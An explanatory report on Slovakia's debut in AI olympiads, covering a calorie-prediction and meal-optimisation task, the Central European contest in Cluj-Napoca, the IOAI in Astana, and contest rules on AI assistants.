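This is a slightly odd use of machine learning, because the formula already gives the exact answer, but having that answer lets students see precisely how wrong each model is. They reported the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean square error (RMSE). If a model is off by 10, 10 and 40 kcal on three meals, the MAE is 60/3 = 20 kcal. The RMSE is √((100 + 100 + 1,600)/3) ≈ 24.5 kcal, which is higher because squaring gives the large error more weight.

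The result depends heavily on which inputs the student chooses. With a separate input for each food, 40 training meals are far too few to learn the energy values of a hundred or more ingredients. A simple linear model should do very well if the inputs are the total grams of protein, carbohydrate and fat, because only three main numbers then need to be fitted, roughly 4, 4 and 9 kcal per gram.

NIVAM also suggested inputs that could reveal the answer, such as the ratio of protein to calories. A model given both this ratio and a meal's protein could calculate the calories by division, so a tiny error would not show that it had learned anything about food.

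### The healthier version as an optimisation problem

In the second half of the task, students chose three meals and programmed an alternative to each. Each alternative had to have at least 25 per cent fewer calories than the original, less carbohydrate and a higher share of protein. NIVAM allowed students to swap ingredients, change the amounts or add something rich in protein, such as tofu. It suggested popular Slovak dishes as a starting point.

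None of this strictly requires machine learning. Mathematicians know the general form as the diet problem, in which one looks for the amounts of food that satisfy a set of nutritional limits and are best by some measure. Let xᵢ be the amount of ingredient i in units of 100 g, and let eᵢ, cᵢ and pᵢ be its energy, carbohydrate and protein per 100 g. If the original meal has energy E₀, carbohydrate C₀ and protein P₀, NIVAM's conditions become

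Σ eᵢxᵢ ≤ 0.75 E₀

Σ cᵢxᵢ < C₀

Σ pᵢxᵢ / Σ eᵢxᵢ > P₀ / E₀

In the last line, "share of protein" is assumed to mean the share of the meal's energy that comes from protein, since NIVAM did not specify. The example meal is 300 g of cooked pasta with 100 g of full-fat curd cheese, with nutritional values rounded to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Per 100 g | Energy | Carbohydrate | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
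| Cooked pasta | 150 kcal | 30 g | 5 g |
| Full-fat curd cheese | 190 kcal | 4 g | 12 g |
| Low-fat curd cheese | 70 kcal | 4 g | 12 g |

The original has 640 kcal, 94 g of carbohydrate and 27 g of protein, so the new version may have at most 480 kcal. Let x be the amount of pasta and y the amount of low-fat curd cheese, again in units of 100 g.

NIVAM's conditions alone do not define a sensible meal. One spoonful of low-fat curd cheese satisfies all three. The example therefore needs a minimum portion, say the original 400 g, or x + y ≥ 4. It also needs an objective, a quantity to make as large or as small as possible. A cook who wants to stay close to the original dish might keep as much pasta as possible:

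maximise x

subject to 150x + 70y ≤ 480, 30x + 4y < 94, x + y ≥ 4 and x, y ≥ 0, plus the condition on protein

Extra curd cheese only adds calories, so the best plan uses just enough to reach the required portion size, and y = 4 − x. The energy limit becomes 150x + 70(4 − x) ≤ 480, or 80x ≤ 200, so x can be at most 2.5. The answer is 250 g of pasta and 150 g of low-fat curd cheese, which meets all the conditions. It has exactly 480 kcal, 81 g of carbohydrate and 30.5 g of protein. At 4 kcal per gram, the protein supplies 25.4 per cent of the energy, compared with 16.9 per cent in the original.

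A full day's diet works the same way, with more foods and more limits, such as a minimum for fibre and a maximum for salt, and a computer does the algebra. NIVAM's task had no such limits, so "healthier" meant only better by its three measures. Graders gave 0 to 100 points for the quality of the result, the originality of the solution and the clarity of the commentary. Unlike the diacritics task, it had no leaderboard.

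### Checking a menu from a language model

A student could also ask a language model for a lighter version of the dish. Suppose it proposes 280 g of pasta with 120 g of low-fat curd cheese and describes the meal as "about 450 kcal, 30 per cent less than the original". A language model can produce a plausible total like this without adding up the calories in the ingredients.

To check the menu, a program ignores the stated total, looks up each ingredient, multiplies by the weight and tests every condition separately.

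| | Original | Calculated version | Language model's version (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 640 kcal | 480 kcal | 504 kcal |
| Change in energy | – | −25% | −21% |
| Carbohydrate | 94 g | 81 g | 88.8 g |
| Protein's share of energy | 16.9% | 25.4% | 22.5% |

The language model's version meets the carbohydrate and protein requirements but exceeds the energy limit by 24 kcal. The program can reject it, or send the failed condition back to the model and ask for another attempt. It then has to run every check on the new version, since a change that fixes the calories may cause another condition to fail.

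The check also depends on matching each ingredient to the right database entry. If the program matches "curd cheese" to the full-fat kind, the calculated version appears to contain 375 + 285 = 660 kcal, more than the meal it was meant to improve.

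## The Central European olympiad in Cluj-Napoca

Four of the eight Košice qualifiers competed in the first Central European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (CEOAI) in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, from 14 to 19 July 2026, two weeks before the international olympiad opened in Astana. Babeș-Bolyai University hosted the contest and organised it with the Romanian education ministry and the Nitro Association, the group behind the contest's online platform. The organisers announced it as CEOAI, but by the end of the week it was also called EUROAI.

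### Five hours for three tasks

Countries sent teams of four, but each student competed for an individual score. Students had five hours for three tasks on each of the two contest days. RKB reports that each task was worth 100 points, so the maximum score was 600.

This timetable comes from informatics. The *Regulations* of the Central European Olympiad in Informatics (CEOI) prescribe two five-hour rounds with three tasks each and teams of up to four. The content, however, was machine learning. The IOAI's announcement from the previous December, *Central European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described two days of practical challenges modelled on the IOAI. Contestants had an average of 100 minutes per task, compared with about two hours at the IOAI.

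They worked on the Nitro platform, which Romania also uses to select its national team. The organisers offered it to every accredited country for training students or running a national selection. Using it could have saved Slovakia some work in its pilot year, but UPJŠ did not say whether it used the platform for the final in Košice.

European teams could travel to Cluj-Napoca or compete online, and countries outside Europe could enter as guests. Online contestants could solve the same tasks, but their participation was unofficial. They presumably could not win medals, which, according to RKB, went to half of the official contestants.

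The host planned a broader event than the contest RKB describes. Babeș-Bolyai University's early announcement, *Central-Eurpean Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the computer science faculty's plans for sections on AI in health, the environment, education and ethics. On the opening day, the university still referred to both theoretical and practical tests. Reports published after the event mention neither the sections nor a theoretical test.

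### Six tasks in at least five fields

None of the six task statements seems to be public. The best description is a list of fields from the Romanian education ministry, reported by Dumitrescu (2026) in *Romania wins one gold, seven silver medals at first Central European Olympiad*. The list includes computer vision, optical character recognition (turning pictures of text into text), mathematical and physical modelling, model interpretability and machine learning security. Contestants trained their own models on datasets that were new to them.

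Interpretability means finding out why a model gives the answers it does. Suppose a model separates oak leaves from beech leaves almost perfectly, but all the oak photographs have grass in the background. The model may have learned to recognise grass instead of oak leaves. A contestant can test this by covering one part of a photograph at a time and measuring how much the model's output changes. If covering the leaf makes no difference but covering the background does, the model is using the background to classify the photograph.

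Security tasks often concern inputs that someone has altered to fool a model. A very simple image classifier multiplies the brightness xᵢ of each pixel, from 0 to 1, by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

score = Σ wᵢxᵢ

If the score is above zero, the answer is "stop sign". An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε does the most damage by darkening the pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative ones. The score then falls by

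ε × Σ |wᵢ|

If an image has 10,000 pixels and the weights have an average size of 0.01, their sizes add up to 100. Changing each pixel by ε = 0.02, two per cent of the brightness range, then lowers the score by 2. A sign that had scored 1.5 now scores −0.5, and the classifier no longer recognises it, although a person would hardly notice the difference. Neural networks have the same weakness, but the attacker has to use the network itself to calculate the best direction to change each pixel. A contest task could be to build such an attack, detect one, or train a model that resists it. It is unknown which of these, if any, the students in Cluj-Napoca faced.

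Computer vision was the only one of the ministry's five fields to have its own block in the Slovak preparatory course. The lessons on neural networks may have covered some of the others.

### A winner with 323 points

Roman Mielamud, who had just finished school in Kyiv, won the olympiad with 323 points out of 600, or 53.8 per cent. None of the reports explains the scoring scale, so his score alone doesn't show how difficult the tasks were. Under the formula that the IOAI used in Beijing, a student who had the best result on every task and came close enough to the scientific committee's solutions would have scored 600. If EUROAI used the same formula, then either other contestants beat Mielamud on several tasks or nobody came near the committee's solutions on some tasks.

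Mielamud had been much less successful at the IAIO in Ljubljana five months earlier. UOI's *Mielamud Roman Ihorovych*, a record of the student's competition results, lists 26th place out of 95 and a bronze medal. The two fields were about the same size, but the opponents were different and half of the IAIO is a theory round. A student's rank can therefore differ greatly between two AI olympiads within half a year, even if their ability hasn't changed much.

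RKB gives the medal rule as the usual one. Had all 94 contestants in the Ukrainian count been official, it would have meant about 8 gold, 16 silver and 23 bronze medals. The real numbers were probably a little lower, since some contestants took part online. The reports from individual countries account for fourteen medals:

| Country | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 2 | 0 | 0 |
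| Romania | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| North Macedonia | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Slovakia | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Czechia | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Romania won eight medals, which is too many for one team of four. The informatics olympiad CEOI allows the host country to enter a second team, and EUROAI seems to have done the same. If Romania had exactly two teams, all of its students won medals.

### Who won Slovakia's bronze?

In August, UPJŠ wrote that the four-member Slovak team had brought home a bronze medal from Cluj-Napoca. Teraz.sk's *Stredoškoláci zo Slovenska uspeli na olympiádach v umelej inteligencii* (2026) repeated this five days later. RKB reported only that Slovakia had won one bronze. Readers of the first two accounts would assume the four students had earned the medal together.

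The medals almost certainly went to individual students rather than to teams. UOI's *Європейська ШІ 2026* (2026), the Ukrainian report, lists two gold medallists in a team of four and no medal for the other two, which would be impossible if teams won medals as a unit. Sasho's *Три бронзени медали за Македонија на Европската олимпијада по вештачка интелигенција* (2026) names the three students, each from a different school, who won North Macedonia's three bronzes.

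The simplest explanation is that one Slovak student won a bronze medal and UPJŠ credited the whole team with it. "Bronze" could conceivably mean that Slovakia placed third in the separate team ranking, in which Ukraine came second, but none of the reports mentions team medals. Third place would also be surprising because Slovakia had at most one individual medallist, while North Macedonia had three.

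None of the three accounts of the Slovak result gives the student's name, although UPJŠ named the bronze medallist from Astana in the same press release. UPJŠ did not publish the four students' scores either. RKB links to the olympiad's official results for the winner's total but gives no Slovak scores or medal cut-offs. Without these figures, it is impossible to tell how close the other three students came to a medal.

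One medal is slightly fewer than expected for a team of four, but it is weak evidence of the team's ability. If every contestant had an even chance of a medal, a team of four would win one or none 31 per cent of the time. The Slovak team also had no predecessors to learn from, and Slovakia may have sent its best four students to Astana instead. The Czech team won no medals.

### Ninety-four contestants or more than two hundred

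Reports of the attendance differ by a factor of two.

| Source | Students | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| UOI | 94 | 24 |
| RKB | 90, some online | more than 20 |
| Romanian education ministry | more than 90 | more than 20 in Europe, plus invited delegations |
| Host university | more than 200 | 32 |

The high figures come from Universitatea Babeș-Bolyai's *Comunicat de presă* (2026), a press release from the opening day. *Over 200 students from 32 countries participate in Central European Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an English-language report by the Romanian news agency AGERPRES, repeats the figures from that release, so it is not an independent count.

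The different country counts are fairly easy to reconcile. Babeș-Bolyai University's *Programme* (2026) for the opening ceremony scheduled a parade of 32 countries, each delegation under its flag, so that count probably excludes online teams. The ministry counted only European countries and mentioned the invited delegations separately. If the Ukrainian total also covers only the European teams, the other eight countries were guests.

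The number of students is harder to explain. Thirty-two teams of four make 128, and a second Romanian team brings the total to 132, far below 200. Two leaders for each country would raise it to 196, so the university may have counted every delegation member as a student. It may also have included people who had registered to compete online, since the December announcement mentioned no limit on their number.

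The better figure for the contest itself is 94. UOI wrote that Mielamud finished ahead of 93 others, which suggests that it counted from the ranking, and two of the other reports give similar figures. The university published its total before the contestants had started the tasks.

### Between two international olympiads

Despite its Central European name, the contest was open to students from across Europe when it was announced in December, and the medallists included students from Ukraine and North Macedonia. The host university still called it CEOAI on 15 July. Three days later, UOI called it the European Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence and gave the Central European name as an alternative. In August, UPJŠ used both, writing the older name in full with "EUROAI" in brackets.

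The contest's affiliation is less clear. The IOAI published the announcement on its website, in the first person ("We are proud to announce"), and recommended the contest as preparation for the next IOAI. In an update for member countries, the IOAI also listed the contest among its subregional olympiads, the level below four large regions such as Africa and Europe.

The main evidence linking the contest to the IAIO is UOI's statement that the organisers had followed "IAIO standards". The IOAI, however, had promised a contest aligned with its own standards. The format supports the IOAI's version, since two days of practical tasks at a computer resemble its contest far more than the IAIO's, which combines a theory round and a programming round. UOI may have confused the two abbreviations, but Ukraine does compete in the IAIO, so it could also have meant the phrase literally.

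John Shawe-Taylor, president of IRCAI's olympiad, the IAIO, spoke at the opening ceremony. The programme described him as a "distinguished guest", while Bogdan Miron spoke for the contest's International Committee. The visit shows that the IAIO and the organisers were on friendly terms, but it doesn't show that the IAIO was in charge. Romania takes part in both international olympiads, and the host faculty planned to use the Nitro platform to choose the Romanian team for the IAIO in 2027.

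EUROAI also has its own governing board, and two Ukrainians, Melisa Galiba and Anton Tsypko, won seats on it during the week in Cluj-Napoca. EUROAI is therefore most likely an independent contest that the IOAI recognises and that has good contacts with the IAIO.

### Serbia in 2027

According to RKB, Serbia will host EUROAI in 2027 and Czechia in 2028. Before the contest in Cluj-Napoca took place, the IOAI had already chosen Serbia to host a European Olympiad in AI (EOAI) in 2027. It called this the first European olympiad and listed it one level above the Cluj-Napoca contest, so at that point it clearly regarded them as two competitions.

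The two contests have probably merged since then. The Cluj-Napoca contest took a European name, and Serbia is due to host both its next edition and the IOAI's European olympiad in the same year. Still, neither the IOAI nor EUROAI seems to have announced a merger, and if the contests are now the same, the IOAI's "first" European olympiad would be EUROAI's second edition. If they are separate, Slovakia will have to decide whether to send a team to one or both.

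## The international olympiad in Astana

The other four qualifiers from Košice had places at the IOAI in Astana. Teams arrived there on 2 August 2026, two weeks after the contest in Cluj-Napoca ended. The original host was the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, but IOAI (2026) announced a change of host on 21 March, less than four weeks before the Slovak final.

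### The move from Abu Dhabi

Elena Marinova, who chairs the IOAI's board, attributed the move to "recent developments in the Middle East" without giving details. She said the board and MBZUAI had made the decision jointly as a precaution. Astana offered safety, easy travel, government support and an experienced local team, and the olympiad could keep its August dates.

The new host was the Competitive Programming Federation of Kazakhstan. It had recently staged the International Biology Olympiad and the ICPC World Finals, a programming championship for university teams, but it had only nineteen weeks to prepare for about 500 students. According to the slides for IOAI's *Community Meeting* (2026) on 30 June, the organisers still had no hotel room prices less than five weeks before teams were due. MBZUAI remained involved, and Astana Hub (2026), a local partner, listed it as a global partner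 of the olympiad.

### Two days of six hours

The medal contest took place at the Kazakh National University of Sports on 4 and 6 August. Students had from 9:00 to 15:00 each day to solve three tasks, for a total of 600 points. They programmed in Python, mostly in Jupyter Notebook, an editor that runs a program in small pieces and shows the result of each.

The 2025 rules give a good idea of the working conditions. In Beijing, the IOAI gave every contestant the same kind of laptop and access to a graphics processor with at least 24 GB of memory. Contestants could open only a few websites, including the documentation for PyTorch and scikit-learn, two Python libraries for machine learning. TensorFlow, another widely used library, was not available, so a student who had learned only TensorFlow would have had to switch. For Astana, a technical appendix to the rules covered libraries, hardware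 and permitted websites.

IOAI's *Republic of Kazakhstan* shows a demanding timetable. On 3 August, students had a compulsory practice round at 7:00, which is 4:00 in Slovakia. The opening ceremony was at noon, and a five-hour team contest followed, ending at 20:00. The first medal round began the next morning. Over 32 hours, including a night's sleep, students spent 13 hours in contests or practice.

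The team leaders translated the tasks from 5:00 to 8:00 on both contest days, then stayed in quarantine until half an hour after the contest started so that nobody could pass information to a contestant.

### Preparing at home

Before travelling, students received three tasks that did not count towards the result. The Times of Central Asia reported that students had a month to work on them, while the IOAI's slides give the dates as 1 to 15 July. Both could be right if the organisers accepted solutions for two weeks but students could keep working on the tasks until the first contest day, almost five weeks after their release.

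The home round overlapped with the Cluj-Napoca contest, which ran from 14 to 19 July. A student who entered both would have lost some preparation time. Slovakia probably sent four different students to each event, which would have avoided this problem.

The preparation was worth the effort, because the first medal round built on the themes of the home tasks. Half of the 600 points therefore came from problems related to ones students had already studied. The second round had three new problems.

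One home task was to train a model that guides a delivery robot to a package and then to the right destination, avoiding obstacles. This is a natural problem for reinforcement learning, the field that did not have its own block in the Slovak course. In a common method, Q-learning, the program stores a value Q for each action *a* in each situation *s*. After every move it updates the value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

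Here *r* is the reward for the move, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions available in s′. The number α sets the size of the correction, and γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 10 and other moves earn nothing, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all values starting at zero. When the robot first steps from a neighbouring square onto the destination with the package, the value of that step rises from 0 to 5. When it next reaches the neighbouring square from one square further back, the value of that earlier step rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. Over many attempts, the values spread backwards from the destination until they mark out a route.

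The situation has to include both the robot's position and whether it is carrying the package. Otherwise the program has only one set of values for each square, even though the best direction changes once the robot has picked up the package.

### Twenty Questions with only fifteen

Another home task was an AI version of Twenty Questions. Contestants had to identify a hidden animal from roughly 1,400 possibilities with at most 15 yes-or-no questions.

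Each question splits the remaining animals into a "yes" group and a "no" group. If the two groups are always equal, ten questions can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 animals and eleven can distinguish 2¹¹ = 2,048, so eleven are enough for 1,400 animals, with four questions left over.

Real questions rarely split the animals so evenly. The table below shows how many animals remain if the answer always leaves the larger group, with fractions rounded up.

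| Questions asked | Even split | 60:40 split | 70:30 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 700 | 840 | 980 |
| 5 | 44 | 110 | 236 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 41 |
| 11 | 1 | 6 | 29 |
| 15 | – | 1 | 8 |

A program succeeds even in the worst case if it can always find a question that splits the remaining candidates 60:40 or more evenly. With 70:30 splits, eight candidates remain after the last question in the worst case.

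To choose between questions, a program can calculate how much information each one is expected to give. If a share *p* of the remaining animals would get a yes, the expected information in bits is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A question that splits the animals evenly gives 1 bit of information, a 60:40 split gives 0.97 bits and a 90:10 split gives 0.47. To find one animal among 1,400, a program needs log₂ 1,400 ≈ 10.5 bits. At the start of the game, "Is it a penguin?" gives less than 0.01 bits, because the answer is almost certainly no.

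The harder part is that some questions have no clear answer, such as "Is it dangerous?" for a camel, and a language model that answers the questions can also make mistakes. A program that deletes every animal that does not fit an answer may therefore delete the right one.

The four spare questions can protect against one wrong answer. Fifteen answers can form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns. To allow for one mistake, each animal needs 16 patterns of its own, one with every answer correct and 15 with a single wrong answer. The 1,400 animals therefore need 1,400 × 16 = 22,400 patterns, which is within the limit. Fourteen questions would be too few, since 1,400 × 15 = 21,000 is more than 2¹⁴ = 16,384. The Hamming code, a classic method for correcting errors in data, shows that the scheme works for up to 2,048 animals. Fifteen is therefore the smallest limit at which a perfect player can survive one wrong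 answer, though it isn't known whether the organisers chose it for that reason. The scheme also requires very artificial questions, such as whether the animal is on a particular list of 700.

A more practical program keeps a probability for every animal and deletes none. For example, an owl, a bat, a penguin and a salmon might be equally likely at first, with each answer right 90 per cent of the time.

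| | Owl | Bat | Penguin | Salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| "Can it fly?" Yes | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| "Does it lay eggs?" Yes | 75% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

After each answer, the program multiplies each animal's probability by 0.9 if the answer fits and by 0.1 if it doesn't, then rescales the results so they add up to 100 per cent. If the hidden animal is the bat and the second answer was a mistake, the bat still has an 8.3 per cent chance, which later answers can raise.

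### What a scored task looks like

RKB briefly describes two of the six scored tasks in Astana. In one, students trained a classifier, and in the other they improved an existing language model. The first round continued the home tasks, so its three problems probably included versions of the delivery robot and the animal game. IOAI (2026) promised to publish the tasks and data within six weeks of the contest, so next year's entrants can practise on them.

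One such problem was "Concepts", from the first medal round in Beijing the year before. It reversed the animal game, so the contestant's program gave the hints and a language model on the judging server guessed the word. An IOAI solution repository's *IOAI 2025 Day 1* (2025) describes the data as a list of possible hints (such as Box, Weapon, Society and Fire), a list of words the guesser could choose from, and a target word. The program had to output four sequences of at most ten hints. The guesser then produced its ten best guesses, and the score depended on how confidently it had found the target.

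Suppose the target is "matchbox" and the other words are "candle", "rifle" and "crate". In this simplified version, the raw score is the probability the guesser gives the target, and all the probabilities are invented.

| Hints | Candle | Rifle | Crate | Matchbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Fire | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Box | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
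| Box, Fire | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Box, Fire, Weapon | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

A baseline that picks hints at random might average a probability of 0.05. A better program tries every hint on its own and keeps the best one, "Box", at 0.33. A stronger program then tests each remaining hint together with "Box" and adds "Fire", which raises the probability to 0.65. It stops when another hint would lower the probability.

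Choosing ten hints one at a time from a list of 100 takes 955 tests, while trying every possible set of ten would take more than 17 trillion. This step-by-step search can miss the best set, because two hints that work well together may each look weak alone.

Contestants could use pretrained language models with fewer than a billion parameters, so they could run these tests by having a small model play the guesser. The model on the server might associate words differently, so a careful contestant might test the hints on two or three small models and keep only the hints that work on all of them.

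The IOAI's scoring formula gives the baseline zero points and the maximum result 100. Suppose the best contestant reaches 0.85 and the committee's solution 0.90. The maximum is then 0.85, because that is higher than nine tenths of the committee's result, 0.81. "Box" alone earns 100 × (0.33 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 35 points, and "Box" with "Fire" earns 75. Points were evidently hard to earn on the real task, since the repository includes a solution, credited to Australia and Brazil, that was worth only about 16.

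### What a percentage point is worth

Under this formula, the same improvement can earn far more points on one task than on another. An extra percentage point of accuracy earns 10 points on a task with a baseline of 70 per cent and a maximum of 80, but only about 1.4 on a task with a baseline of 20 and a maximum of 90. In Beijing, contestants could see both the baseline and the best result so far, so they could estimate where another hour of work would earn the most points.

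When the baseline is high, the formula can also award full points for a small improvement, because the nine tenths apply to the committee's whole result, not to its improvement over the baseline. If the baseline is 90 per cent and the committee reaches 98, nine tenths of 98 is 88.2, which is below the baseline. The best contestant's result then becomes the maximum. If that is 91 per cent, an accuracy of 91 earns the full 100 points and 90.5 earns 50, although neither is close to the committee's 98.

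The 2026 organisers appear to have kept a similar formula. In *Contest Rules*, IOAI's introduction to the 2026 rules, they said later updates would not substantially change the format. In a separate track for AI systems, they also scaled each task's scores to the best result.

The winner in Astana scored 428.49 points, an average of 71.4 per task. The winner in Cluj-Napoca scored 323, but because the scoring is relative, the difference doesn't show that the tasks in Astana were easier.

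### Robots for the teams

In the team challenge, which did not count towards the medals, teams programmed robots from Galbot, a sponsor of the olympiad. They could prepare at home from 10 July, and all of them competed in a simulation on 3 August. The ten best then practised on real robots at Alem.ai, an AI centre in Astana, and competed in a three-hour final on 7 August.

Programs that work in a simulation often fail on a physical machine. If a robot reaches for a box with an 80 cm arm and its shoulder joint is one degree off, the hand misses by about 1.4 cm, which can be enough to knock the box over. Cameras, lighting and friction add further errors. A program for a real robot therefore has to check where the hand is and correct the movement, even if the simulated robot never needed this.

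The ten finalist teams had a harder week than the others because their practice period, from 4 to 6 August, coincided with the medal contest. UPJŠ did not mention a result for the Slovak team in the challenge.

### GAITE, the contest with hints

GAITE stands for Global AI Talent Empowerment. IOAI says the program is meant to help countries and territories with little olympiad history join on an equal footing. By the end of June 2026, seven countries and territories were accredited for GAITE and 124 for the main contest.

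In Beijing, GAITE contestants worked for six hours on the same two days as everyone else. Their first-day tasks were similar to those of the main contest, and their second-day tasks were simpler. They could ask for hints on both. For Astana, the organisers described GAITE as the "IOAI competition + hints", so they may have dropped the simpler second-day tasks.

A hint can help a beginner a lot. In the animal game, a student who has never heard of information theory might spend hours writing clever questions. A hint to prefer questions that split the remaining animals evenly would let that student move on to the programming.

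GAITE contestants are ranked separately. In Beijing, the top twelfth received a Level One award, the next sixth Level Two and the next quarter Level Three, the same shares as for gold, silver and bronze in the main contest. Slovakia, which was new to the IOAI but had taken part in other olympiads, entered the main contest.

### How many students took part

Both RKB and UPJŠ counted 471 contestants from 108 countries. The counts are probably not independent, since RKB's photograph of the Czech and Slovak teams is on a UPJŠ server.

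Other reports give slightly different attendance figures. Argumenty i Fakty's *Третий год подряд* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives 465 students from 105 countries. Polskie Radio's *Polish students excel at the international AI Olympics* (2026) lists 103 countries and territories, and Astana Hub reports about 500 participants from 110. The higher figures come from the opening days and may include students who registered but did not compete.

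The number of medals implies a field of about 440 students, some 31 fewer than the 471 that RKB gives for the main contest. GAITE may explain the difference, as seven GAITE teams of four would make 28 students. The 471 therefore probably includes GAITE contestants.

### Medals and cut-offs

The olympiad awarded 37 gold, 73 silver and 110 bronze medals, so gold went to places 1 to 37, silver to places 38 to 110 and bronze to places 111 to 220. Neither RKB nor UPJŠ reported the cutoff scores.

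A member of the Russian team placed first overall, according to the Russian news agency PrimaMedia (2026). Dauzhan Beketov from Almaty came second, according to DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall*.

| Country | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Poland | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kazakhstan | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Czechia | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Slovakia | 0 | 0 | 1 |

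Russia finished first in the team standings, followed by China and Poland. These standings favour countries with more contestants. Poland and Kazakhstan each had eight students, twice as many as qualified from Slovakia, and all sixteen won medals.

### One Slovak medal

Jozef Steinhübl, the student from Modra, won Slovakia's medal, a bronze. UPJŠ did not publish his score or rank, but bronze medallists placed between 111th and 220th.

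RKB reports that Slovakia won one medal in total, so the other three qualifiers won none. UPJŠ did not report their results, and they may not all have competed. In its press release, UPJŠ wrote that four students had qualified and that it had prepared a Slovak delegation, but it named only Steinhübl as representing the country in Astana.

If they did compete, one of them may have received an honourable mention. Under the 2025 rules, a student without a medal receives one if fewer than half of the contestants scored higher on either of the two days, even if the student did poorly on the other.

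Czechia, also taking part for the first time, won two medals to Slovakia's one. Its silver medallist finished between 38th and 110th, ahead of every Slovak. But a difference of one medal is weak evidence of a difference in strength between the teams. If both countries had four contestants, each with an even chance of a medal, the teams would win different numbers of medals 73 per cent of the time. In Cluj-Napoca, Slovakia won one bronze and Czechia won no medals, so each country won two medals over the summer.

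The next IOAI takes place in Singapore from 4 to 10 July 2027, a month earlier in the year. The organisers plan a month of preparatory work at home beforehand, according to IOAI's *Call For Tasks*. Slovak students would have to do much of it in June, before the school year ends. A national final in mid-April would leave the team eleven weeks to prepare instead of nearly sixteen.

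## AI assistants for contestants and AI systems as contestants

A language model can write much of the code needed for an AI olympiad, so the organisers have to decide how much of this help contestants may use. In 2026 the IOAI also let AI systems enter a contest of their own.

### One small model for everyone

At the 2025 IOAI in Beijing, every contestant could use the same AI assistant, built into the contest platform. Three months before the contest, the organisers planned to offer ChatGPT 4o. Students could use it to improve their code, find bugs and ask questions, according to IOAI's *Second version of the Contest Rules is here* (2025). The scientific committee excluded DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers, and anything more advanced as "too powerful for the educational objectives of the IOAI".

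By August the assistant was now GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, with a limit of 4,000 tokens per query. IOAI banned all other chatbots and coding assistants. Contestants' programs could not call outside models unless a task specifically allowed it.

A token is a word or part of a word, and 4,000 tokens are roughly 3,000 words of English. Code uses up tokens faster than English does. If a line of Python takes 12 tokens, a 250-line program takes 3,000. That leaves 1,000 for the question, and for the answer too if the limit covered both. A contestant could paste in a faulty function but would have had little room for a long task statement together with all the code. The rules set no limit on the number of queries, so the assistant was most useful to students who could break a problem into small questions.

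The committee applied similar reasoning to other tools. It left out software libraries that automatically search for good training settings or choose a model. It also removed GitHub and Stack Overflow, two websites where programmers share code, partly to stop students from retrieving programs they had prepared at home. It turned down a request for access to an archive of research papers because some papers contain code.

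When the translation website did not support a team's language, the organisers themselves used a stronger model, GPT-4, to translate the tasks and gave the translation to the team leaders to edit.

### The rules in Astana, Cluj-Napoca and Košice

In June 2026, IOAI included a heading for large language models (LLMs) in the technical appendix to the Astana rules, so it evidently regulated them again. It is not publicly known which model, if any, contestants could use. GPT-4o-mini was two years old by then, and keeping it would have given students a much weaker assistant than those they could use at home.

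No rule on AI assistants at EUROAI seems to be public either. Fodor (2025) reports in *Romania's Cluj to host first edition of Central European Olympiad* that the contest adapted its rules from established science olympiads, and the IOAI announced that EUROAI would follow the IOAI's structure. Both descriptions are consistent with banning AI assistants completely and with allowing a single approved model.

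It is also unclear what AI assistance UPJŠ allowed in the Slovak home round and final. The home task on missing accents required students to use SlovakBERT and train it only on Wikipedia text, but a student could follow those rules and still have a chatbot write the whole program. In the task on healthier meals, graders rewarded originality and clear commentary, which a chatbot can also write.

### Enforcing a ban

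In Beijing, the organisers supplied the laptops, blocked most of the internet, kept phones out of the hall, and monitored and recorded every screen. Schools can use a simpler version of these controls. The Australian Mathematics Trust's *2026 AIO Coordinator Instruction Sheet* requires supervisors at the Australian Informatics Olympiad to make sure that students use no AI tools, including those built into text editors. This works only if supervisors can recognise such tools, which may appear only as a suggested line of grey text.

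Organisers have less control over contestants who work on their own computers. IATI, an informatics tournament, allows each competitor only one screen in 2026 and requires an internet connection good enough for screen recording, but a recording does not show a phone next to the keyboard. SIL, an informatics league for teams, bans generative AI, including models that run on a team's own machine, but these leave no trace in internet traffic. The Swiss informatics olympiad, SOI, tells students to solve the tasks on their own but lets them use AI for research. This rule is more realistic, though a student who asks an AI how a method works may get a finished solution.

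Organisers could look for signs of AI in the submitted code, but in a small contest even a few false alarms matter. Suppose 7 of the 37 students who solved the Slovak home round had broken a ban on AI, and a detection program caught 80 per cent of offenders while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of honest students. On average, it would flag 5.6 offenders and 1.5 honest students, so about one accusation in five would be false. The number of offenders and the detection rates are invented, and nothing suggests that anyone in the Slovak contest cheated.

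Rerunning the code doesn't solve the problem either, because it can confirm a program's score but not who wrote it. OpenAI reproduced every submission on the record leaderboard of Parameter Golf, an open machine-learning contest in which people could work with AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves). OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* still reported new difficulties with reviewing submissions and giving credit for them.

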